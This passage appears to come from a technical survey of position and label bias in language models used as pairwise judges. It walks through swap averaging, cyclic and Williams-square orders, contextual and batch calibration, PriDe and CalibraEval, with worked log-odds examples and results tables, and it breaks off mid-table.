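Everything so far assumes that the shift toward the first slot is the same whichever option is there. Suppose instead that the shift is 1.0 when A comes first but only 0.2 when B does, and that B is really the worse act, with a true log-odds for A of −0.3. The log-odds that A wins are then

−0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7 when A comes first;

−0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 when B comes first.

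The two log-odds average to +0.1, so A wrongly wins the pair. Averaging the probabilities also picks A (0.668 and 0.378 average to 0.523). In general, the averaged log-odds are off by half the difference between the two shifts, here 0.4, and the winner is wrong whenever that error is larger than the true gap and has the opposite sign.

The two answers are not enough to detect the problem, because there are three unknowns (the gap and two shifts) and only two measurements. Log-odds of 0.7 and −0.5 could come from two different shifts, but they are also exactly what a constant shift of 0.6 would produce if A were stronger by 0.1.

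Comparing more pairs is of limited help. If each option has its own first-slot pull that is the same against every opponent, the averaged log-odds still fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with half of each option's pull added to its strength, so a transitivity test can't detect the bias. If the difference between the two orders varies a lot across pairs, a constant shift describes the order effect poorly. This variation is a reason to distrust the averages, but it doesn't show how to correct them. Cai and colleagues give a condition under which a judge's order effect can be separated from the items' strengths, and asking every pair in both orders satisfies it. However, their model has a single b for each judge, so the result doesn't cover a pull that changes with the content.

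Such pulls seem to exist. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that compared two answers, one of which displayed source titles or citation markers. As a control, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of identical answers with no citations. Order made a difference when one answer displayed citations but not in the controls, so a researcher who had measured b on the control pairs would have concluded that there was nothing to correct.

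If a vivid vignette gains more from coming first than a dull one does, the gain is not obviously an error. The average is supposed to estimate a preference that doesn't depend on order, but nobody can observe that preference because a prompt has to list its options in some order.

### Three or more options

With n options, permutation averaging works as follows. Print the options in several orders, keeping the labels in their usual places. In each order, find the label that now belongs to option i and read its probability. Then average:

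averaged probability of option i = (1/m) × (sum over the m orders of the probability of option i's label in that order).

In work on multiple-choice exams, Zheng and colleagues used this averaging as the baseline that a method needing less computation had to match. Because n options have n! possible orders (6 for three options, 24 for four and 120 for five), they used only the n cyclic orders, in which the list rotates one place at a time. For three options, these are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option appears once in every slot and once with every label. Other sets of n orders with that property gave similar results. The method assumes that order doesn't affect the model's assessment of the content, which is the same assumption that failed in the last example.

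Cyclic orders don't balance which option follows which. In ABC, BCA and CAB, B comes directly after A twice, and C never does. A also comes somewhere before B in two of the three orders. With three options, adding the reversed lists (CBA, BAC and ACB) fixes this because it gives all six possible orders. With four options, the rotations and their reversals never put A next to C. Experimenters can instead use a Williams square, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, which places every option once in each slot and once directly after each of the others.

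The imbalance matters most when "tie" is one of the options. If the choices are act A, act B and "equally wrong", rotating them puts A before B in two of the three orders. A judge that ignores the third choice and always picks the act it reads first will then have a cyclic average of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, although it has no preference. Averaging over all six orders gives each act 1/2. Keeping "equally wrong" last and swapping only A and B compares the acts fairly in two calls instead of six, but any bias toward or away from the last position still affects the tie rate.

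If each slot's pull is constant on the log-odds scale, averaging the probabilities over all n! orders always ranks the options correctly. This is because every order can be paired with the one in which two given options swap places, and the stronger option always has the larger total probability across the pair. A set of cyclic orders usually doesn't include the swapped order, so averaging probabilities over it can rank two close options incorrectly. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this problem because each option appears in every slot exactly once, so the pulls add up to the same total for every option.

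Flattening gets worse as options are added. If a model gives 0.97 to whichever of four options comes first and 0.01 to each of the others, averaging over every order gives each option 0.25.

### How much averaging changes the results

*Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of models that take audio, describes permutation methods as reliably reducing position bias but requiring extra computation. These methods often make the judgments only slightly more accurate.

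Shibata and Miyamura (*LCES*, 2025) used pairwise comparisons to grade student essays. For each essay topic, they sampled 5,000 pairs and asked a model, in both orders, which essay was better or whether the two tied. They recorded 0.5 whenever the two answers conflicted or either was a tie. They then trained a small neural network to turn these results into scores, and compared the scores with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

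| Judge | Verdicts that changed after a swap, TOEFL essays | Agreement without correction | Agreement with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |

On a second set of essays, written by American school students, no judge's agreement changed by more than 0.009. Doubling the number of calls therefore made little difference to agreement, even for a judge that changed half its verdicts. I suspect the baseline explains this.

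Shibata and Miyamura drew their pairs at random from all the ordered pairs, so most of the position bias in the uncorrected verdicts cancelled out over 5,000 comparisons. They therefore compared using both orders with using one random order. It is also unclear whether the second 5,000 calls would have helped more on new pairs, since agreement kept rising with the number of pairs.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports the better-controlled test, on a different task. The judges read one text and picked a score from a list of five descriptions. This made scoring a multiple-choice question, and the judges favored some positions in the list over others. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, averaged over orders in which every score appeared equally often in every position.

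Each of six judges scored every text ten times, with the list in one fixed order, in ten random orders, or in a balanced set of five rotations and their reversals. Since the number of readings was the same, any advantage over the fixed order had to come from varying the order. Scores from the balanced orders correlated better with human ratings than scores from the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.018 to 0.083, and never did detectably worse. Most of the gains were in judges with strong biases. Balanced orders beat random ones in only 2 of the 12 combinations, by about 0.015.

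Averaging over three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order barely changed the bias.

Small changes in correlation can still change which candidate ranks first. When the researchers used the scores to rank four candidate texts, the top candidate differed between the fixed and balanced orders on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may come from tie-breaking, because a fixed order mostly yields whole-number scores, so candidates will often tie. A ranking of moral principles could have the same problem.

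### What a 50–50 average means

An average of one half can come from a model that gives A a probability of 0.5 in both orders, or from one that gives 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other. In the second case the model has chosen by position, and any preference it has shows up only as small differences in probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, averaging the log-odds of 0.99 and 0.02 gives A a probability of 0.587, but changing the 0.99 to 0.98 gives exactly 0.5. Because an error of one percentage point can decide whether the average shows a preference, it is safer to call this case no usable answer than to call it indifference. Reporting p₁ and p₂ beside the average lets a reader tell the two cases apart.

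*Who Judges Matters* (2026) includes judges near this extreme. Across its swap pairs, 55.4% of verdicts reversed, more than the 50% that sampling noise alone could produce. Gemma chose the first slot about 88% of the time. A judge that did this regardless of content would reverse on 79% of pairs, and its average would approach 0.5 on every pair. The study scores each reversed pair 0.5, which removes the slot-following but also weakens the preferences that remain.

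If flips reflect indifference, a judge allowed to answer "Equal" should do so on the pairs it had been flipping. Zarei and colleagues' DeepSeek judge almost never did, despite its many flips. For three other judges, the pairs called "Equal" in both orders were noticeably more alike than the pairs given a winner (0.893 against 0.865 on the similarity measure). This gap was much clearer than the one between flipped and consistent pairs. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't detect a difference in quality, which could be true even if a real difference exists.

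A stated tie can mislead too. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a step of the evidence. Two human annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. When strictly instructed to ignore citations, judges stopped rewarding the worse answer for its citations, but often declared a tie instead. Those ties lost information about which answer was better, although "tie" was the right answer for pairs with identical content.

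### Utility Engineering and the indifference reading

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential use of averaging to study models' values. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, by answering "A" or "B". For most experiments they sampled each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the outcomes, sampled again and pooled the counts, which amounts to averaging the probabilities. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has a normally distributed utility, and the chance of preferring x to y depends on the difference in means divided by the combined spread. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three sampled outcomes was below 1%.

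Mazeika and colleagues correct for order, but they also argue that always answering "A", or always "B", is a way models have learned to express indifference when they are not allowed to state it. GPT-4o leaned toward "A" on its uncertain pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". Two findings support the argument. Fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders. GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

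A constant shift toward one slot predicts all of this without any strategy, because it flips only the close pairs. Averaging improves the fit because it removes the shift, whatever produced it. The findings are therefore a good reason to average, and they show that a model whose answers flip can still have preferences, but not that it is indifferent between the options in a flipped pair. Suppose GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, and answered "A" in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000. Pooling the counts would make each of those sums equal in value to one car, though the model would presumably take $6,000 over $2,000. Raising the sum in small steps and reading the answer probabilities would show how wide this range is.

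The flattening described earlier also affects one of the paper's trends. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more confident preferences, but they measured confidence after averaging. They also found that order effects become rarer in larger models, and a smaller b raises the averaged confidence even if the strengths stay the same.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects to the forced choice itself. *Utility Engineering* had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* compared the same countries on two rating scales, in both directions and with three repeats. GPT-4o produced a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found neutral answers in other models too. It offered 24 models the answers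 "Equal Preference" and "Depends" when asking about their stated values, and between 48.2% and 100% of responses were neutral.

*Utility Engineering* averaged the answers from both orders. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries and only favoured a slot, this would give 50–50 for every pair, and there would be no hierarchy to report. Something about the countries must therefore be tilting the forced answers. "No preference" could also reflect a trained reluctance to rank lives, and "Depends" does not mean that the two options are equal. The tilt is reproducible in other domains too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

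However, the reply establishes less than the original claim. A consistent tilt toward one option under forced choice can be very slight, and a model that would decline to choose whenever it could may never act on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* itself reports a gap between the fitted utilities and what the models do. Averaging over orders can remove the effect of position from a forced choice, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model would make that choice unforced has to also offer a neutral answer and ask that version in both orders.

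## Calibrating with content-free prompts and batch averages

Asking about every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Calibration avoids this by estimating the model's bias toward a slot or label once and subtracting it from answers collected in a single order. The estimate can come from a prompt with nothing to judge or from the average of the real answers.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced the content-free version, contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use* for a different problem. They classified texts with GPT-3 using few-shot prompts, which show the model some worked examples before the text to be classified. The examples biased the answers, because GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were common among them or came near the end. When the examples were three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested labeled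 nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

Their correction has four steps:

1. Replace the text to be classified with a content-free string and leave the rest of the prompt alone. They used "N/A", the word "MASK" in square brackets, and an empty string.
2. Read the probability of each label for each string, scaled so that the labels add up to 1.
3. Average over the strings. The result is the label prior.
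4. Divide each label's probability on a real text by its prior, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In one prompt with two example reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. After the division, a real review has to score above 61.8% to count as positive. (The paper's formula for the last step uses a softmax instead of simple rescaling. The winner is the same, but the probabilities are distorted: with no bias at all, 0.99 would become 0.88.)

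| Task | GPT-3 parameters | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 175 billion | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| News topics | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Film reviews | 175 billion | 4 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Textual entailment | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Even here, the choice of string affected accuracy. With one example review in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free string, 74.2% with "N/A", and 79.0% with the three standard strings averaged. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 in 2021 only continued text and had not been trained as a chat assistant.

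### Blanking both vignettes

To adapt the method to the moral prompt, a researcher replaces both vignettes with "N/A" and keeps the instruction, the headings "Situation 1)" and "Situation 2)", and the request for a number. The model's probabilities for "1" and "2" then give the prior. With three content-free strings, a study of 126 pairs needs 129 calls instead of 252.

With two options, dividing by the prior is the same as subtracting on the log-odds scale:

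corrected log-odds of the first slot = observed log-odds − log-odds on the blank prompt.

For the invented violations A and B, the gap is 0.3 and b is 1.0, both in log-odds. If the blank prompt gives the first slot a probability of 0.731, its log-odds are 1.0, equal to b. The observed probability of 0.786 for A in the first slot has log-odds of 1.3, so subtracting 1.0 leaves 0.3, a probability of 0.574. If the blank prompt gives the first slot only 0.60, its log-odds are 0.405, and subtracting that leaves most of the bias in place.

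| First slot on the blank prompt | Bias left over | A first, corrected | A second, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.786 | 0.332 |
| 0.60 | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.427 |
| 0.731 | 0 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| 0.90 | −1.197 | 0.290 | 0.817 |

The method assumes that the bias is the same with and without content. It reduces the bias whenever the blank's log-odds have the same sign as b and are less than twice its size, which for a b of 1.0 means a blank reading between 0.5 and 0.881. But the leftover bias of 0.595 in the second row still flips the verdicts on A against B and B against C, and it still produces a cycle if B comes first against A, C first against B, and A first against C.

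The blank must be especially accurate when the bias is strong. If b were −2.35, the position effect that *BayesJudge* estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, a perfect blank would give the first slot a probability of 0.087. A blank reading of 0.15 would leave a bias of about 0.62 in log-odds uncorrected, which is more than the effect estimated for GPT-4o-mini.

A content-free prompt also measures the bias of only the layout it uses, so each layout needs its own prompt. The prompt measures position bias plus label bias with the usual numbering, but position bias minus label bias when the labels are exchanged.

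The assumption may fail more often for pairs than for few-shot classification. In the GPT-3 prompts, the examples caused much of the bias, and they stayed in place when the researchers blanked the text to be classified. In a pairwise prompt, the vignettes are most of the text. If a model favors the second vignette because it is closest to the question, replacing both vignettes with one-word blanks removes most of the difference in their distance from the question.

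### What a model does with two blanks

"N/A" is not always a content-free input. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested contextual calibration on QNLI, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both were "N/A", Google's PaLM 2 leaned toward "entailment", the label for yes, probably because the two strings matched. Contextual calibration divides by this prior, which penalises "entailment" on real questions. The small version of PaLM 2 fell from 81.2% accuracy to 56.9%, not far above guessing, while the large version rose from 64.7% to 69.7%. Over 13 tasks, the correction lowered the small model's average from 66.2% to 62.4% and raised the large model's from 75.2% to 77.8%.

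A forced choice between two wrongs partly avoids this problem, because two matching strings suggest that the acts are equal, which favors neither slot. But the problem returns if "equally wrong" is a permitted answer. Suppose the blank prompt gives "equally wrong" 0.98 and each act 0.01, and a real pair gives "equally wrong" 0.90, the first act 0.08 and the second 0.02. After the division, "equally wrong" has a probability of only 0.08 and the first act has 0.73, so the correction has turned a confident tie into a preference for the first act.

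The 0.98 is realistic. When Zhao, Wang and Chen ran control comparisons with identical answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a tie in all 1,200 cases and DeepSeek V4-Flash in all 400. Those answers contained real text, but two "N/A" answers are also identical.

Without a tie option, a prompt that asks which of two blanks is worse has a false premise. A chat model may still pick a number, but it may instead say that the situations are missing or ask for them. In that case, its first token is likely to be "I" or "Both", and the labels "1" and "2" get little of the probability. If "1" has 0.02 and "2" has 0.01, rescaling gives "1" a prior of 0.667 that is based on only 3% of the distribution. Researchers should therefore check the total probability of the labels on the blank prompt before using it.

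Stronger wording can get the model to answer. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) gave eight chat models a prompt such as "You must choose one. If you had to pick, which would it be?", followed by options made of random letters. They sent thousands of these prompts and counted how often each model picked each slot. Counting works even when the provider hides the probabilities, but the added pressure to choose changes the prompt. They also used the counts to decide where to put the correct answers in multiple-choice exams, so their results don't test whether a model's slot preference among random letters matches its preference among real options.

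Another possible fix is to use placeholder text that looks more like the real inputs. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposed domain-context calibration, which replaces "N/A" with random words from the dataset, matching the average text length, and averages the prior over several draws. In the moral prompt, random words drawn from all the vignettes would replace each vignette.

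In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of blank on models that compared pairs of responses. They measured how well each model's verdicts agreed after swapping the slots and after swapping the labels. Their measure was Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table gives averages over three datasets.

| Judge | No correction | "N/A" | Random words |
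|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Correcting with "N/A" made all six judges less consistent on average. Correcting with random words made three of the weaker judges slightly more consistent and the other three less consistent, including both that were already consistent. These results are direct evidence against the assumption, because subtracting the true pull should have made the verdicts agree more.

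*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) found much the same in a broader test of ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Contextual calibration substantially worsened label bias in instruction-tuned models. Calibrating with random words reduced the bias in many settings, but mostly failed with instruction-tuned models when the prompt had eight or more examples.

None of these tests used moral comparisons, and the judge models are old. Still, the results make a blank prompt a poor default for calibrating a chat model. Anyone who wants to use one can check it by sending a few real pairs in both orders and seeing whether the corrected probabilities agree.

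### Averaging over the real answers

Batch calibration, the alternative that Zhou and colleagues proposed, estimates the prior from the real prompts instead of blank ones. It averages each label's score over the whole batch and removes that average from every answer. It needs no extra model calls and no labelled data. On the same 13 tasks, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small PaLM 2 and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. About 10 unlabelled items were enough for a good estimate of the prior.

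The method treats any lean toward one answer in the average as bias, so it can remove a real difference when one answer is correct more often than the other. On the large model, it lowered scores by about three points on each of two paraphrase tasks whose correct answers are unevenly split, although the uneven split may not be the only cause.

For pairs, the researcher can make the assumption true by assigning the options to slots at random. Let d be the unbiased log-odds that one option in a pair beats the other. If a coin toss decides which comes first, the log-odds that the first slot wins are b + d half the time and b − d the other half, so their expected value is b. The true winner is in the first slot half the time in expectation, however lopsided the pair is. This result depends on b being constant, but not on the Bradley–Terry model or transitive preferences.

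If slots aren't assigned at random, the correction can be worse than no correction. The next table shows the correction applied to the three violations with strengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0 and a b of 1.0, using the four arrangements from the earlier table of cycles. The log-odds are for the first slot in the comparisons of A with B, B with C, and A with C.

| Printed first in each pair | Log-odds of the first slot | Average | After subtraction | Result before | Result after |
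|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 1.3, 1.3, 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | Correct ranking | Cycle |
| B, C, C | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 | Reversed ranking | Cycle |
| A, B, C | 1.3, 1.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.6 | Cycle | Correct ranking |
| B, C, A | 0.7, 0.7, 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.3, −0.3, 0.6 | Cycle | Correct ranking |

In the first row the worse act always comes first, so the average includes 0.4 of real preference as well as the bias. Subtracting that average turns a perfect ranking into a cycle, and would do so even if b were zero. If slots are assigned at random, these three pairs have eight equally likely arrangements. The raw answers give the correct ranking in one of them and the corrected answers in six.

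Fitting the strengths and b together would correct the first row, since 1.3 + 1.3 − 1.6 gives the true b of 1.0. Cai and colleagues use a model of this type, which treats display order as one more variable in each comparison. But the calculation assumes that the unbiased log-odds add up, and therefore that there are no cycles. If the unbiased log-odds were 0.3 for A over B, B over C and C over A, and the researcher printed the pairs in list order, the fit would overestimate b by 0.9 and give the ranking C, B, A.

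### How many pairs, and which average

The average over random slots still has sampling error. Its standard error is about the root-mean-square gap divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With a root-mean-square gap of 1.0, that is 0.22 for 21 pairs and 0.09 for 126. An estimate off by two standard errors on 21 pairs would leave a bias of 0.44, enough to reverse judgments on pairs 0.3 apart. The 10 items that were enough for PaLM 2's classification tasks are too few for close moral comparisons.

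A balanced design can remove this error. In the circular design for seven principles described earlier, every principle comes first as often as it comes second. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the strengths cancel and the average log-odds over the 21 pairs are exactly b. But subtracting the average can also remove a real cycle. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 0.3 each, and that the winner comes first each time. All three answers then have log-odds of 0.3 + b, and subtracting their average leaves zero on every pair. Assigning the slots at random can hide a cycle this way only by chance, so it suits a study of transitivity better.

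Dividing by the average probability and subtracting the average log-probability are different corrections, although Zhou and colleagues treat them as the same. Averaging probabilities underestimates b when some pairs are lopsided. If b is 1.0, half the pairs have a gap of 3 and the other half a gap of 0.3, the first slot's average probability is 0.639. That corresponds to a b of only 0.57. The remaining 0.43 is larger than the 0.3 gap, so it still flips the close pairs. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.0, but this average is unstable when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

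The median avoids both problems. When slots are assigned at random, the log-odds scatter evenly on either side of b, so the median probability estimates σ(b), and one extreme answer barely moves it. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) had already used essentially this correction in *LLM Comparative Assessment*. They had models compare texts such as summaries, then moved the threshold for a first-slot win away from 0.5 until each slot won half the time. They asked every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each slot exactly half the time.

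The new threshold helped most when the model was most biased toward one position. The largest FlanT5 model tested picked the first summary in only 13% to 26% of comparisons, and the threshold raised its accuracy on single comparisons by 4.1 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the quality being judged. A smaller FlanT5 model, which picked the first summary 37% to 47% of the time, gained 0.1 to 1.2 points. The threshold also improved the rankings, even though the data already included both orders of each pair. The rankings were based on win counts, and a judge that always picks the same position gives each text in a pair one win, so the counts lose any preference between the texts that was present in its probabilities.

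Moving a threshold requires a probability for each pair. With only one written verdict per pair, the share of first-slot wins can reveal a bias but not which verdicts to change. Calibration also doesn't change a model's standards. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) calibrated models that scored texts and still found a gap between their scores and human scores, which it attributes to different standards of evaluation.

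### One prior for how many questions

A batch average applies the same correction to every comparison in the batch, so the comparisons should share the same position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages and found a stronger preference for the first response when they judged relevance (a position score of 0.20) than when they judged naturalness (0.06). The score was also at least 0.20 for English, Spanish and Norwegian, but below 0.10 for French, Hindi and Yoruba. A prior pooled over all of these would correct some comparisons too little and overcorrect others, biasing them toward the second response.

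*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a similar difference between two replications of political science studies. One model favored the second-listed statement by about 3.6 percentage points in the first study and had almost no net bias in the second, although swapping the order changed nearly the same share of verdicts in both (8.8% and 8.5%). The paper does not compare these figures with those from earlier single-order runs, because an uneven split in those runs could reflect either position bias or a real imbalance between the slots. Randomly assigning statements to slots would have removed that ambiguity.

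A stored prior can also go out of date quickly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, and the share of first-slot choices ranged from 11% to 92%. In two runs on the same day with the same film summaries, GPT-3.5 chose the first slot 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other. The prior should therefore come from the same run as the answers it corrects.

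For moral comparisons, this is a reason to estimate a separate prior for each prompt and perhaps for each level of severity. But Wasson and colleagues had only 21 pairs at each level. Splitting the batch makes every estimate noisier, so it is worthwhile only if the pull differs between levels by more than the added error.

Even a precise average can miss flips toward opposite slots, because they cancel out. When Zarei and colleagues put the article last, GPT-OSS-120b's flips split almost evenly between the slots. Its average pull would be near zero, so batch calibration would leave those flips in place. Detecting them requires judging the same pair in both orders.

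## Estimating the bias from a sample of pairs and subtracting it

Judging a few pairs in both orders exposes hidden flips, and each pair also gives an estimate of the bias without a blank prompt or randomly assigned slots. A researcher can subtract that estimate from the answers to pairs asked only once. The best-known method of this kind is PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation"), which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023 for multiple-choice exams.

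### Splitting an answer into prior and belief

PriDe treats the probability of a label as the label prior multiplied by the model's belief in the option that the label names:

observed probability of a label = (prior of the label × belief in the option it names) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula requires the belief to stay the same wherever the option appears, and the prior to stay the same whichever option takes the label. The prior combines the slot pull and the label pull, and the method doesn't need to separate them.

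On a log scale the product becomes a sum. Suppose the model sees a question with n options in all n cyclic orders. Each option takes each label exactly once, so when a researcher adds up one label's log-probabilities over the orders, the belief terms come to the same total for every label. So do the Z terms. The totals differ between labels only by n times the log of the prior, which leads to this algorithm:

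1. Draw a random sample of the items and ask each one in all n cyclic orders.
2. For each sampled item, average each label's log-probability over the orders, exponentiate the averages, and rescale them to add up to 1. The result is that item's prior.
3. Average these priors over the sample to get a global prior.
4. Ask every other item once, divide each label's probability by the global prior, and rescale.

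The sampled items skip the last step, because averaging each option's probability over the orders already gives their answers.

With two options, the cyclic orders are the two halves of a swap pair. The invented violations A and B have a gap of 0.3, and b is 1.0. When A comes first, the first slot's log-odds are 0.3 + 1.0, or 1.3. When B comes first, they are −0.3 + 1.0, or 0.7. The average is 1.0, which corresponds to a prior of 0.731 for the first slot. An accurate blank prompt would have given the same prior, so dividing by either one corrects the remaining pairs in the same way.

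The gap between A and B cancels out of that average, so a lopsided pair gives as good an estimate of the bias as a close one. In a batch average, the gaps add sampling error. If the probabilities are exact and b is the same for every pair, a single swap pair gives b without error. If b varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten swap pairs give a standard error of 0.16.

PriDe puts its answers on two scales. It averages probabilities for the pairs in the sample, which flattens preferences, and divides by the prior for the rest, which doesn't. A's probability against B would be 0.559 if the pair were in the sample and 0.574 if it weren't. A researcher who wants to compare the sizes of preferences should average log-odds instead of probabilities for the sampled pairs.

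### Cost and early results

If a researcher permutes a share α of N items, the number of prompts is

N(1 + α(n − 1)).

With an α of 5%, 1,000 four-option questions take 1,150 prompts, compared with 4,000 if every question is asked in all four cyclic orders. The saving is smaller for pairs, which have only two orders, so a method that asks about every pair can save at most half the prompts. For example, asking 126 moral comparisons once and repeating 13 of them in the swapped order takes 139 prompts instead of 252.

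The formula counts prompts and assumes that each one returns probabilities. If the provider hides them, a single verdict on each remaining item isn't enough, because the correction works by dividing probabilities. Zheng and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3.5-turbo, so they sampled 100 answers per prompt to estimate the probabilities.

They tested PriDe on 20 models, mostly from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families, using the exam benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. With the same amount of compute, it evened out accuracy across the labels better than cyclic or full permutation did, especially when compute was limited. Part of that advantage comes from the experimental set-up, because with limited compute the permutation methods corrected only a fraction of the questions. The prior hardly changed when the sample grew from 2% to 20% of the questions.

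Zheng and colleagues also estimated a prior from 5% of the questions in one of five domains and applied it to the others. The prior still reduced the bias, but accuracy fell slightly when the domains were very different, for example from humanities questions to ARC's school science. They recommend estimating a new prior when the material changes, which takes little computation. All these models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

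PriDe mostly changed answers the model had been unsure of. With two options this must be so, because subtracting b reverses a verdict only if the observed log-odds lie between zero and b. If b is 1.0, that means a first-slot probability between 0.5 and 0.731. Cyclic averaging also overturned some confident answers. Zheng and colleagues compare averaging to pooling several experts, but a simpler explanation is that the bias on some questions was much stronger than the global prior.

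### When the pull differs between pairs

In theory, PriDe lets each item have its own prior, but it applies one global prior to every item outside the sample. A stable global prior shows only that the average is stable, and the priors of individual items may still vary widely around it.

Suppose the bias toward the first slot is 1.4 for A against B, 1.4 for B against C, and 0.2 for A against C, and the researcher has estimated the average of 1.0 exactly. Each pair appears once, with the worse act first.

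| Pair | Pull | Observed log-odds | After subtracting 1.0 | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A against C | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The uncorrected answers give the right ranking because the violations happened to be presented in a favorable order. After the subtraction, C beats A and the three violations form a cycle. Asking about every pair in both orders recovers the true gaps, because each pair's own bias cancels, provided it is the same whichever violation comes first.

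If the pulls are normally distributed around the global value with a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting that value gives the wrong winner on 27% of pairs with a gap of 0.3 and 12% of pairs with a gap of 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the figures are 12% and 0.8%. The standard deviation is worth checking, and it can be estimated from the same sample as the prior, since half the difference between a swap pair's two log-odds is that pair's own pull.

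### Learning a curve instead of a single shift

Li and colleagues question a different part of PriDe, the assumption that prior and belief simply multiply. Their method, CalibraEval, learns a curve g that turns an observed probability into a corrected one. The curve can have any shape as long as a higher observed probability for a label never gives a lower corrected one. With two options, PriDe is a special case in which g subtracts the same amount from every log-odds.

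To fit the curve, they ask about each pair in a sample three times and read the probability of label "A" each time:

- s₀ comes from the original prompt.
- s₁ comes from a prompt that lists the responses in reverse order but lets each keep its label.
- s₂ comes from an ordinary swap, in which "A" still comes first but names the other response.

The fit then chooses g to minimise the sum, over the sample, of

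[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]².

The objective can be computed without knowing the correct answers. An unbiased judge's probabilities for "A" would add up to 1 across s₀ and s₂, where the label names different responses, and would be equal in s₀ and s₁, where it names the same response. The last term, with λ set to 0.5, favors a curve g that keeps s₀ and s₂ apart. Without it, a curve that returned 0.5 for every input would be a perfect solution.

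If the only bias is a constant pull toward one label, the last term makes the objective smallest when every corrected probability is 0 or 1, even for pairs that are almost equal. The fitting procedure may stop before reaching that minimum, but nothing in the objective ties the corrected values to the model's actual confidence. They are suitable for picking winners but are a poor input for a Bradley–Terry fit.

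Li and colleagues tested the method on the same six judges and three datasets as the content-free prompts. The table shows the average agreement after swaps, measured by Fleiss's kappa.

| Judge | No correction | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
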